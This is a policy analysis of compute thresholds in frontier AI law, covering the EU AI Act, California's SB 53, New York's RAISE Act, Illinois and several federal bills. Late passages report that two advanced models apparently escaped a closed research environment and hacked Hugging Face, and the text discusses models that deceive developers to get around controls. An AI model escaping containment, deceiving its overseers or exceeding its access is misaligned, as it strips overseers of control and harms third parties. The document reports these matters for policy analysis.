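The Commission does not appear to have used its power to change the 10^25 figure. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment software and added two bans. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists 11 changes and reports that the law rolled back nothing already in force, which would include the 10^25 presumption. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 52* leaves the two-week notice and the procedure for contesting the presumption unchanged.

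The guidelines let the standard for the top tier rise while the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP. The tier is for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the Commission says that this does not refer to a fixed level of ability. When a developer contests the classification, officials will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, along with its actual or forecast test results. A developer whose model used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have had a weak case in 2023, when the leading model, GPT-4, had used about twice that, but would have a much stronger one now that the largest known models have used dozens of times more.

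Letting developers contest the classification addresses the lobby paper's complaint better than a tenfold increase in the threshold would have, because the Commission still learns about the model and a developer with a mediocre one can leave the top tier. The developer must send its evidence with the notice. It can't rely on safeguards it has added or plans to add, because the Commission considers even a well-protected model to pose the risk. If officials intend to refuse, they must show the developer a draft decision and hear its response. But the guidelines set no deadline for deciding, and the duties apply in the meantime, so a slow decision could deprive a small developer of most of the benefit.

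### What the public can see

The Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not seem to have published one. Article 52 does not require it to publish developers' notices, their arguments against classification, or its decisions on those arguments, and in its guidelines the Commission promises to keep business information confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many developers have sent a notice, or whether any has persuaded the Commission that its model should not be classified as having systemic risk.

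A published list would only partly fix this. If a large model were missing from it, the developer might have successfully contested the classification, stayed below the threshold or failed to report. Short public summaries of successful challenges would let researchers tell these cases apart and show other developers what evidence the Commission accepts.

### The powers that began in August 2026

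The duty to notify took effect on 2 August 2025, but until 2 August 2026 the Commission could not fine developers who breached it. The Commission expected developers to send a notice within two weeks of 2 August 2025 if they had trained or were planning a model above the threshold and meant to release it after that date. During the first year, it could still classify an unreported model as posing systemic risk.

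Since then, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, require safety measures, order a model off the market and impose fines. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. The maximum fine under the law behind the US Commerce Department's proposed rule is $10,000.

These powers matter most when officials can learn little from the notice. A developer could get its compute figure or its method wrong, and the Commission can now request the records it needs to check them. It can also question a developer that has not sent a notice. Outside estimates such as Epoch AI's could prompt those questions, but they are too uncertain to settle whether the developer crossed the threshold. If it did cross without reporting, its duties apply from the date it crossed, not the date officials found out.

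The Commission's scrutiny of a developer depends partly on whether the developer has signed the code of practice, a detailed set of commitments that companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. Officials will mainly check whether signatories keep to the code. Other developers must explain their own measures and can expect more requests for information. Orrick notes that the guidelines give no legal basis for expecting these developers to volunteer reports on those measures. This matters less now that the Commission can formally demand the information.

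The powers do not yet apply to most of the models that Epoch AI counted. Nearly all of the 33 were released before August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring such models into line with the Act. The guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after its main pre-training run as part of the same model, and apply the extra time to the model's whole life. A company therefore seems able to wait until 2027 even if it does a great deal of further training on a model from early 2025. Under the draft, further training above about 3 × 10^24 FLOP could have created a new model, with duties that applied immediately.

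## The state laws of 2025 and 2026: California, New York and Illinois

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Newsom asked three experts to advise California on regulating the most advanced models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their working group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version in June. Senator Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on its recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. New York's governor signed a similar law that December, and Illinois followed in 2026. All three states set their threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the federal executive order that President Trump had revoked.

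### What the working group said about compute

The group's writers, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, endorsed no bill, but they gave a chapter to how lawmakers should decide which developers a law covers. They described four things a threshold can measure:

- the developer's size, such as its revenue or number of employees;
- the cost of making the model, including training compute;
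- the model's results in tests, for instance of whether it can find flaws in software;
- the model's effects, such as how many businesses use it.

Their main advice was to choose a measure that fits the law's purpose. A revenue test suits a law meant to spare start-ups, while a law against the misuse of dangerous abilities should ideally depend on tests of those abilities. By that standard, compute is nearly always an indirect measure.

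They also gave practical reasons for accepting compute as a proxy, including that developers can estimate it before training. This matters because a company that learns only after release that a law covers its model can no longer follow rules about how to handle the training data.

Bommasani and colleagues repeated most of the objections to compute thresholds from the 2024 research dispute, including better algorithms, inference compute and distillation. They added that compute does not measure how a company distributes its model or how widely people adopt it, both of which affect the harm the model can do. They concluded that lawmakers should not use compute alone, and that it might work best, if used at all, as an easy first filter for finding developers who deserve closer scrutiny. For this they cited both Heim and Koessler, who had defended that use, and Hooker, who had criticized the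 existing thresholds.

They were also wary of general company-size tests. DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, had built a highly influential model, and even OpenAI and Anthropic might count as small by number of employees. A size test could also cover a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. They found tests of a model's abilities more promising, but nobody had settled which ones were trustworthy enough to put in a law.

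Bommasani and colleagues wanted a state to be able to change its threshold quickly, whichever measure it used, and even to replace the measure. They pointed to the EU AI Act, which lets officials consider other evidence about a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

They cited an earlier AI rule in New York that left companies to judge for themselves whether it covered them, and warned that such a rule can fail because few companies conclude that they are covered. The laws that followed their warning carry the same risk because they use training compute as a threshold, and outsiders can seldom determine how much compute a developer has used without its help.

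### What groups and companies told the working group

The group received more than 60 responses to its draft, with academics, businesses and non-profits each contributing at least a quarter. Of those who discussed compute thresholds, some called them useful and necessary and others wanted the group to reject them more firmly, but all acknowledged significant flaws. In the final report, the group strengthened its criticism of relying on compute alone. It did not name the respondents, so the report does not show whether safety groups or companies had pressed for this change. The experts who reviewed the draft included Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung of GovAI, who was lead author on *Frontier AI Regulation*.

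The most detailed published response on thresholds came from Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two staff members of the Institute for Law & AI writing in their own names. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, they preferred compute to company size as a threshold and wanted lawmakers to pair it with capability tests. They thought inference compute had weakened the case for training-compute thresholds less than critics claimed. A model performs better with more inference compute, but when two models have the same amount, the one with more training compute still tends to perform better.

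Their main concern was keeping the threshold up to date. Without updates, they expected any fixed number to end up covering large models that had proved harmless or missing small ones that had become dangerous. They understood why legislators hesitate to let an agency change a law's scope, since an agency might stretch a law about catastrophes to cover ordinary chatbots. They proposed reviews on a predictable schedule and a clause restricting any revised threshold to, for example, the most advanced models in at least one field. They also suggested exempting a model that had been in use for months without adding to the risk in question.

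Arnold and Bernardo feared that legislators would leave out a mechanism for updating compute thresholds unless someone championed it, and gave SB 1047 as an example. They were wrong about that bill, whose final text required a state agency to reset the compute figures every year, but legislators did leave the mechanism out of SB 53.

The companies that published responses avoided the question. Anthropic supported a light requirement for developers to have a safety policy, publish it and disclose their tests. It pointed out that no law yet required developers to have even a policy of their own choosing, but it did not mention compute thresholds. The AI Alliance, an association that promotes open-source AI, did not mention them either in its *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*. It argued that risk depends on use, since a model that summarises a restaurant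 menu can do far less damage than one that summarises a patient's symptoms. This argument, like the similar one in Newsom's veto message, fits medical software better than help with building weapons.

### SB 53 in July 2025

Wiener had introduced SB 53 as a bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. On 8 July, three weeks after the working group's final report, he added duties for AI developers. The new text covered any "large developer", meaning anyone who had trained or begun training a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers would have to publish a safety protocol, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state's Attorney General about serious incidents within 15 days.

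The threshold determined which developers were covered, and their duties extended to their other foundation models, including smaller ones. A developer could leave a model out of its safety protocol, but would have to explain in the protocol how it decided which models posed no material risk of catastrophe. This resembled the compromise that Ball and Ramakrishnan described that month, in which one large training run brings the whole company under the law.

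From 2027, the Attorney General could have changed the definition of a large developer by regulation. The bill required the Attorney General to consider whether developers could determine in advance that the law covered them, how simple the test was, and whether outsiders could verify it. These criteria closely follow the working group's advice. But if poorly funded developers, or ones well behind the frontier, turned out to pose a catastrophic risk, the Attorney General could only report this to the legislature and propose a remedy.

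On 16 July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the bill, and Wiener agreed to a long list of amendments, which the committee's staff set out in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). One amendment added a requirement that a large developer have more than $100 million in annual revenue. The staff took the figure from Anthropic's proposal for a transparency law, published nine days earlier.

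The staff presented the revenue test as a response to the working group's doubts about compute. This was odd, because much of the group's concern was that a compute threshold misses dangerous models, and adding a second condition can only make the law cover fewer developers. The test did serve the staff's other stated purpose, sparing start-ups, and the group had said a revenue test might be appropriate for that.

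Other amendments made the bill stricter. Developers would have to state the thresholds at which they considered a model dangerous, and notify the Attorney General the first time a model reached one. From 2030, they would also need a yearly independent audit of whether they had followed their own protocols. The staff compared a company that assesses itself to a student who marks their own exam. They conceded that there were still few qualified auditors, and expected the delay until 2030 to give the market time to grow.

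### The changes made to satisfy opponents

Wiener narrowed the bill again on 5 September. A second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), was written for a hearing six days later. It says the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns" but does not name the opponent behind each one. Some of the changes match requests in a July letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations.

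| Subject | After the July amendments | Final text | Request in the printed letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue test | More than $100 million, for any duties | More than $500 million, for the full duties | None for a higher figure |
| Models covered | A large developer's foundation models of any size, with exclusions it had to explain | Only models above 10^26 operations | Chamber coalition: focus on frontier models |
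| Changing the definitions | Attorney General, by regulation | Department of Technology recommends, legislature decides | Chamber coalition: keep the decision with the legislature |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | None |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Included | Removed | Chamber coalition: do not treat contractors as employees |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | Chamber coalition: milder enforcement, but no figure |

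The coalition's July letter addressed the text of 8 July, which contained neither the audits nor the revenue test, so it could hardly have objected to them. Some company or association presumably asked Wiener to remove the audits and raise the revenue figure, but the two analyses do not show which.

The coalition's clearest success was on the Attorney General's power to decide who was subject to the law. It objected that the office lacked technical expertise, and suggested that a legislative committee could review the definitions instead. The final law has the state's Department of Technology recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consult academics, companies and open-source developers, and it can propose replacing compute with a measure of capability. But the 10^26 threshold stays in force until the legislature passes another law.

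This was a defeat for the bill's supporters. Secure AI Project, a safety group that co-sponsored SB 53, had praised the Attorney General's power as carrying out the working group's advice. The working group had asked for mechanisms to update thresholds, and a yearly recommendation is a weak mechanism. The coalition's objection had some merit, since a change of scope can impose large costs on a company. Arnold and Bernardo's clause limiting future changes would have addressed much of that objection without leaving every adjustment to the legislature.

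Leaving out models below the threshold may matter more over time. Suppose a large developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and then distils it into a smaller, cheaper one with 10^25. Under the July text, the developer would have had to report on the smaller model or explain how it had decided to exclude it. The final law requires neither, even if most of the developer's customers use that model. The coalition had complained that the July text made developers justify exempting harmless models. That complaint was reasonable for a spam filter built on a small language model, but much less so for a distilled model that has most of a frontier model's abilities.

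The September text also dropped the requirement that developers report when a model first reached one of their own danger thresholds. That requirement was the provision closest to the early warning that safety groups had sought in Washington the year before.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

Under the final law, a foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, whether on integers or on floating-point numbers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun training such a model, and a large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

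The total includes operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A model that uses 9 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning is therefore a frontier model, because its total is 1.1 × 10^26. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposed rule referred to a single training run, which left unclear whether such a model would be covered.

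To be a frontier developer, a developer must also have itself used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, which protects companies that build on other people's models. A start-up that downloads a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^24 does not become a frontier developer. This is simpler than SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold or the EU's one-third rule, but it leaves a gap like the one in the EU's guidelines. If one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the result exceeds the threshold, but neither company is a frontier developer.

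The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, so a fast-growing company can remain under the lighter duties for a time. One that earns $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 becomes a large frontier developer only in 2028. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing would stay under the lighter duties however large its models were. Revenue is easy to verify and a fair guide to whether a company can afford compliance staff, but it understates the resources of such laboratories. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed test, based on spending on AI research and development, would have covered them.

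### What developers owe

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Most companies already publish this information in the documents they issue with a model, and the law accepts those documents instead.

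Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the Attorney General or federal officials.

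Large frontier developers owe considerably more:

- They must publish a framework describing how they test for catastrophic risks, what they do about them, how they protect unreleased model weights and how they use outside assessors. They must follow it, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.
- Their report on each new model must summarise the risk assessments, the results and the part that outsiders played.
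- They must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using their models inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

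The 15-day reporting deadline applies to fewer incidents than it might seem. The July version of the bill would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights. Under the final law, they must report a theft or a loss of control of a model only if it results in death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The developer must report this even if no harm has occurred, provided it happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The working group had advised starting with a narrow definition so that officials would not be overwhelmed by trivial reports. But few companies have frontier models to steal, so theft reports would hardly have overwhelmed officials, and it is most useful for them to learn of a theft before someone uses the stolen model.

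SB 53 uses training compute to determine which developers it covers, but it does not require anyone to tell the state how much compute a model used or that a training run has begun. If a developer publishes nothing, officials can't tell from that alone whether its models are below the 10^26 threshold or whether it is breaking the law. The working group had warned about this weakness, and a one-line declaration of training compute would have reduced it. The quarterly notices that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have given officials that information before the model existed.

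Penalties apply only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones also have duties. The amount depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue test, the maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue, far below the EU's maximum of 3%.

The two revenue figures in the bill's history are therefore hard to compare directly. Under the July version, a company with a frontier model would have had every duty if its revenue was $300 million and none if it was $50 million. Under the final law, both companies have only the basic duties. Wiener removed most of the burden from mid-sized companies and added a light one for the smallest.

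### Supporters and opponents of SB 53

The bill's sponsors were Secure AI Project, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action; the last two had also sponsored SB 1047. They defended the 10^26 threshold much as they had the year before. In a letter printed in the committee's July analysis, Secure AI Project said that the threshold covered only companies spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on training, and that the bill required little beyond what those companies already did voluntarily. Other supporters included the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Policy and several labour unions.

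Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after Wiener narrowed it. The company called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" but warned that it might miss some powerful models. It also wanted developers to give more detail about their tests, and regulators to have the power to update the rules. The previous year, Anthropic had asked that California's agency be able to raise SB 1047's threshold but not lower it. Its new concern about models below the threshold favoured broader coverage, but Wiener had already removed the Attorney General's power to address those models.

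The Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet said they would oppose the bill unless Wiener amended it further. In their September letter, printed in the committee's second analysis, they again argued that the law should depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size. They could now quote the governor's expert working group, and they represented it fairly on this point. The group had cautioned against tests of company size and named DeepSeek as an example of what such tests miss.

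The coalition's alternative, a law based on capability, was less convincing because the coalition did not say which tests it would accept, and the working group doubted that reliable ones existed. The coalition also wrote that the bill applied only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, which overlooked the lighter tier. It failed to get a 60-day grace period to correct violations, or a statement that developers are not responsible for models that unrelated companies have substantially modified.

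Chamber of Progress, another technology trade association, attacked SB 53 for an "arbitrary" threshold of $100 million in compute costs. That threshold was in SB 1047, not SB 53, and the association seems to have carried its argument over from the earlier bill.

Neither OpenAI nor Meta appeared on the committee's lists of supporters and opponents. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025, asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal standard on incident reporting in place of the state's, provided it is at least as strict and aims to reduce catastrophic risk, but it does not treat signing the EU's code as compliance. Meta, a member of CCIA, described the law as a positive step after Newsom signed it. The company had complained about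 SB 1047's burden on open-source developers, and SB 53 omits that bill's shutdown requirement and its ban on releasing risky models.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature had acted first, passing the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 and sending it to Governor Kathy Hochul. The bill, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, defined frontier models using the usual threshold of 10^26 operations, but it also required, as SB 1047 had, that the computing power cost more than $100 million. This condition would have raised the effective threshold as computing became cheaper.

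The act also covered distilled models, which no other compute-based law had addressed directly. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its computing power cost more than $5 million. But the duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for frontier models.

If a company spent $200 million on a large model and $8 million on distilling it, both models would have been subject to the act. If a rival spent $8 million on training its own model on the first company's outputs, that model would have met the definition, but the rival would have had no obligations because it would not have been a large developer. The clause therefore dealt with companies that distil their own models but left out the harder case of a company that distils someone else's.

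The legislature's version was tougher than SB 53 in other ways. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have done.

Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on the bill, and technology companies and investors lobbied against it. In November, Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress. Hochul proposed replacing most of the bill's text with that of California's law. She and the sponsors compromised in December, and she signed the act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it in the new year, a common practice in New York.

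The amendments became law in March 2026. They removed the $100 million cost condition, the clause on distilled models and the ban on risky releases, and adopted California's definitions, including the $500 million revenue test. They also lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline and gained a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

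Both the lobbying and the wish for consistent rules pushed towards California's text, so it is unclear from the outcome which persuaded Hochul. Not every change favoured the industry. With the cost condition gone, the definition now covers a developer that trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations for $80 million. But dropping the distillation clause removed the only provision in these laws for models that fall below the threshold because they learned from a stronger one.

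| | California, SB 53 | New York, as passed in June 2025 | New York, as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | More than 10^26 operations |
| Company test | Revenue above $500 million for the full duties | More than $100 million spent on computing power for frontier models | Revenue above $500 million for the full duties |
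| Main duties | Published framework, model reports, incident reports | Safety protocol, incident reports, no release of unreasonably risky models | Published framework, incident reports |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Updating the definitions | Yearly recommendations to the legislature | No built-in process | New law needed |

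### Illinois and the common threshold

Illinois legislators had been considering such rules since early 2025. Bommasani and colleagues grouped an Illinois House bill from that year with New York's bill, describing both as proposals to require frontier developers to publish safety protocols and undergo yearly outside audits. SB 315, the law Illinois eventually adopted, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as California and New York.

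A state has good reasons to copy the threshold even if it doubts the number. A developer can then count its operations once to know whether it meets the threshold in all three states. A matching threshold also weakens one of the industry's most frequent objections, that differing state laws would create a patchwork, which even Anthropic raised while endorsing SB 53. Copying the number also spares the state from having to defend a figure of its own.

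The drawback is that the threshold the states have copied is hard to change. If California's Department of Technology recommends a lower threshold and the legislature agrees, developers whose models fall between the old and new thresholds will have duties only in California until New York and Illinois change their laws too. A legislature that wants to keep the rules uniform therefore has a reason to keep 10^26 even after it no longer covers the right models.

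## Proposals in Washington after the federal rule was dropped, 2025–2026

Early in 2025, after revoking President Biden's order, the Trump administration asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. The Future of Life Institute asked for mandatory reports of security incidents and a whistleblower programme for the AI industry. Anthropic (2025) urged the government to treat powerful AI as a "critical national asset". The plan, published in July, contained no compute threshold or reporting duty for developers. Under the plan, a centre in the Commerce Department would test advanced models for national security risks in partnership with the companies, so the testing would depend on their cooperation.

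The administration was still relying on voluntary arrangements in early June 2026, when President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported. Advocates of mandatory reporting had to seek it from Congress. Several bills would require it, but none had become law by early December 2026, and any not passed by the end of Congress's term on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

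### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act at the end of September 2025, as Governor Newsom was signing SB 53. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of the developer's revenue. Before releasing such a system, a developer would have to join an evaluation programme at the Energy Department and provide information about the system on request. A developer that released a system without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

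The bill's main duty begins at release, whereas the Commerce rule would have required companies to report planned training runs. Officials would therefore learn about a model later, but they could demand much more, and the developer would have a strong reason to answer. The bill would leave state laws alone. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post written in its author's personal capacity, welcomed the bill as an "exciting step" that would help the government keep up with the technology, and raised only minor criticisms.

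### The Great American AI Act draft

In the House, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to support a bill that would override state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of the Anthropic model Mythos's hacking abilities had persuaded her to support one.

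The draft uses California's definition of a large frontier developer, including its thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. In *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a guide for companies that use AI, the law firm McGuireWoods expected the mandatory duties to affect only a small number of developers. Those developers would have to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, much as they already do under California's SB 53.

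In return, the draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. States could still regulate how people use AI, but Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) notes that critics consider development the more important stage for safety. Supporters argued that replacing differing state rules with a single national standard would help innovation, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The states' compute thresholds already matched, so the argument is stronger for rules that differed, such as deadlines for reporting incidents.

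### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the draft's rules for frontier developers as a separate bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925). Obernolte and Trahan never introduced the full draft as a bill. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called seven weeks from discussion draft to bill fast for Congress.

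The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but replaces California's revenue test with three tiers:

| Tier | Company test, over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Lightest disclosure duties |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on developing AI | Published safety framework, yearly independent audit of compliance with it |
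| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on developing AI | The same, plus assessments by auditors whom the government has licensed |

*Congress moves at tech pace* puts about five companies in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. The bill's middle tier would include some companies that have only basic duties under California law. For example, a developer with a model above 10^26 operations might have earned $300 million last year and $600 million over three years, while spending $2 billion on AI. Its $300 million is below California's $500 million threshold, so it has only the basic duties there, but it would be a large frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act.

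The spending test has the opposite effect on a big company that is only experimenting with AI. A retailer with billions in revenue that spent $200 million on one model above the threshold would face California's full duties but only the lightest federal ones. Governor Newsom's expert working group had warned that a test of company size could catch such companies.

The bill has another gap. A laboratory that raised $4 billion from investors, spent most of it on training and earned only $20 million would stay in the lowest tier, because moving to a higher tier requires both enough revenue and enough spending. Making either one sufficient would fix this.

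### Changing the threshold and reporting incidents

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the FRONTIER Act's compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years. The official could raise the thresholds but not lower them, although *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) calls them adjustable. This limit is hard to reconcile with the bill's next instruction, to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. If better algorithms made a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations dangerous, the official could not lower the compute threshold to include it.

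Anthropic had asked California for a similar one-way rule in 2024, and the legislature refused. The rule keeps an agency from gradually extending its reach to smaller developers. But the company tests already exempt those developers from most of the duties, so the bill could let the official lower the compute threshold without imposing audits on start-ups.

The FRONTIER Act requires much more incident reporting than SB 53 does, because it covers any unauthorised access to model weights and any loss of control, whether or not it causes injury. OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped a closed research environment that summer and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website. If the models were above the threshold of 10^26 operations, the FRONTIER Act would have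 required a report even though nobody was hurt. SB 53 would have required one only if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

State attorneys general could opt in to receive these reports. But the provisions that define a frontier developer, the framework and the yearly audit don't require a company to tell officials that it plans a large training run, which was the central requirement of the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal.

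### Its progress, and its effect on state laws

The House referred the bill to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Four of the bill's six sponsors sit on Energy and Commerce. In August, one of the two who do not, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a September markup, the meeting where a committee amends a bill and votes on it. He also wanted to add rules on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face incident (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In late October, the bill was still before Congress.

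If it passed, the state thresholds would lose their force. Hashim writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Transformer newsletter, 2026) that it would override state laws that seek to govern frontier AI, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, while sparing child safety and some other laws. It could also stop similar proposals in other states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

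The federal bill would at first change little about which models count, since the federal and state thresholds are the same. Its larger effect would come later. California's legislature could otherwise lower the state threshold after one of the yearly reviews due from 2027, but the bill might prevent that. The national threshold could be raised without a new Act of Congress, but not lowered.

### Bills with other triggers

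Two other proposals show that Congress has not settled on counting operations. One is the AI Kill Switch Act, from Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require companies to report incidents and have the technical means to shut down, slow or suspend a model. It would apply to companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue, and generally to models that took at least $100 million worth of computing power to develop. Penalties could reach $20 million a day.

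By Heim and Koessler's figures, $100 million buys about 2.8 × 10^26 operations in 2026. The bill's cost test is therefore already looser than the usual threshold and would become looser each year, like the similar condition in SB 1047.

The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a bill that would create a public registry of frontier models at NIST. Developers would have to register a covered model before putting it on the market and give the government the weights and software needed to run it. The National Security Agency would have 21 days to test the model, but release would not depend on the agency finishing its tests. The registry would show outsiders which developers consider their models covered, which the state laws do not do.

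### The companies' proposals of June 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal law in June, the same month as the Great American AI Act draft. OpenAI's blueprint called for evaluations of severe risks, transparency reports comparable across companies, outside audits, and a "procurement gate", presumably a condition models would have to meet before the government bought them.

*MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, objected that these requirements depend on test methods and documents that don't exist yet. It argued that OpenAI had listed the requirements as obligations when they were steps in a sequence with unstated prerequisites. The objection is fair for audits, which can't be better than the standards auditors apply. It is also a reason to keep some duties that don't need mature tests,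 such as reporting training compute or a theft of weights.

Anthropic gave exact figures for who should be covered. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for companies that meet both of these conditions:

- they develop models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train;
- they earn more than $500 million a year from AI, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

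The compute figure is a tenth of the one Anthropic had suggested in 2023. The company said only that its thresholds reflected its current understanding of the training that potentially dangerous models require. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, that compute would fall eightfold in three years, which is close to the tenfold cut in Anthropic's figure. The new figure also matches the EU's. Anthropic added that the compute needed for a dangerous model might keep falling, and that a threshold based on capabilities might eventually make more sense.

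The lower compute threshold would mainly cover more models from large developers, because the company test keeps it from bringing in many more developers. A distilled model of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, for instance, falls outside SB 53 but would be covered under Anthropic's plan. The spending alternative would also cover a laboratory with investors but no customers, which the California and FRONTIER tests both place in a lighter tier.

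Anthropic's previous proposal, in July 2025, set its company threshold at about $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. The new revenue threshold is five times higher and counts only revenue from AI.

Developers would publish a safety framework, a document with each significantly riskier model, and a report on their overall risks every six months. They would certify each year that they had followed their framework, and they would have an independent evaluator publish a review of their risk report. They would report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days. Stolen weights would count even if nobody was hurt, but loss of control would count only if it caused death or injury, which makes the loss-of-control provision narrower than the FRONTIER Act's.

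None of these duties would give officials notice before a large training run, a requirement Anthropic itself had proposed in 2023. The framework would also bar evaluators from disclosing confidential details, including a model's size and cost. Outsiders would learn far more about a model's risks than SB 53 requires developers to disclose, but not necessarily how much compute was used to train it.

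Anthropic said Congress should override state rules only if it passed a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework, and then only for the functions Congress had chosen to take over.

### The leaked draft bill

Anthropic then turned the framework into a draft bill and gave it to a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that the 37-page draft never mentions Anthropic. The company acknowledged the draft, however, and a spokesperson said it represented the framework's proposals, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

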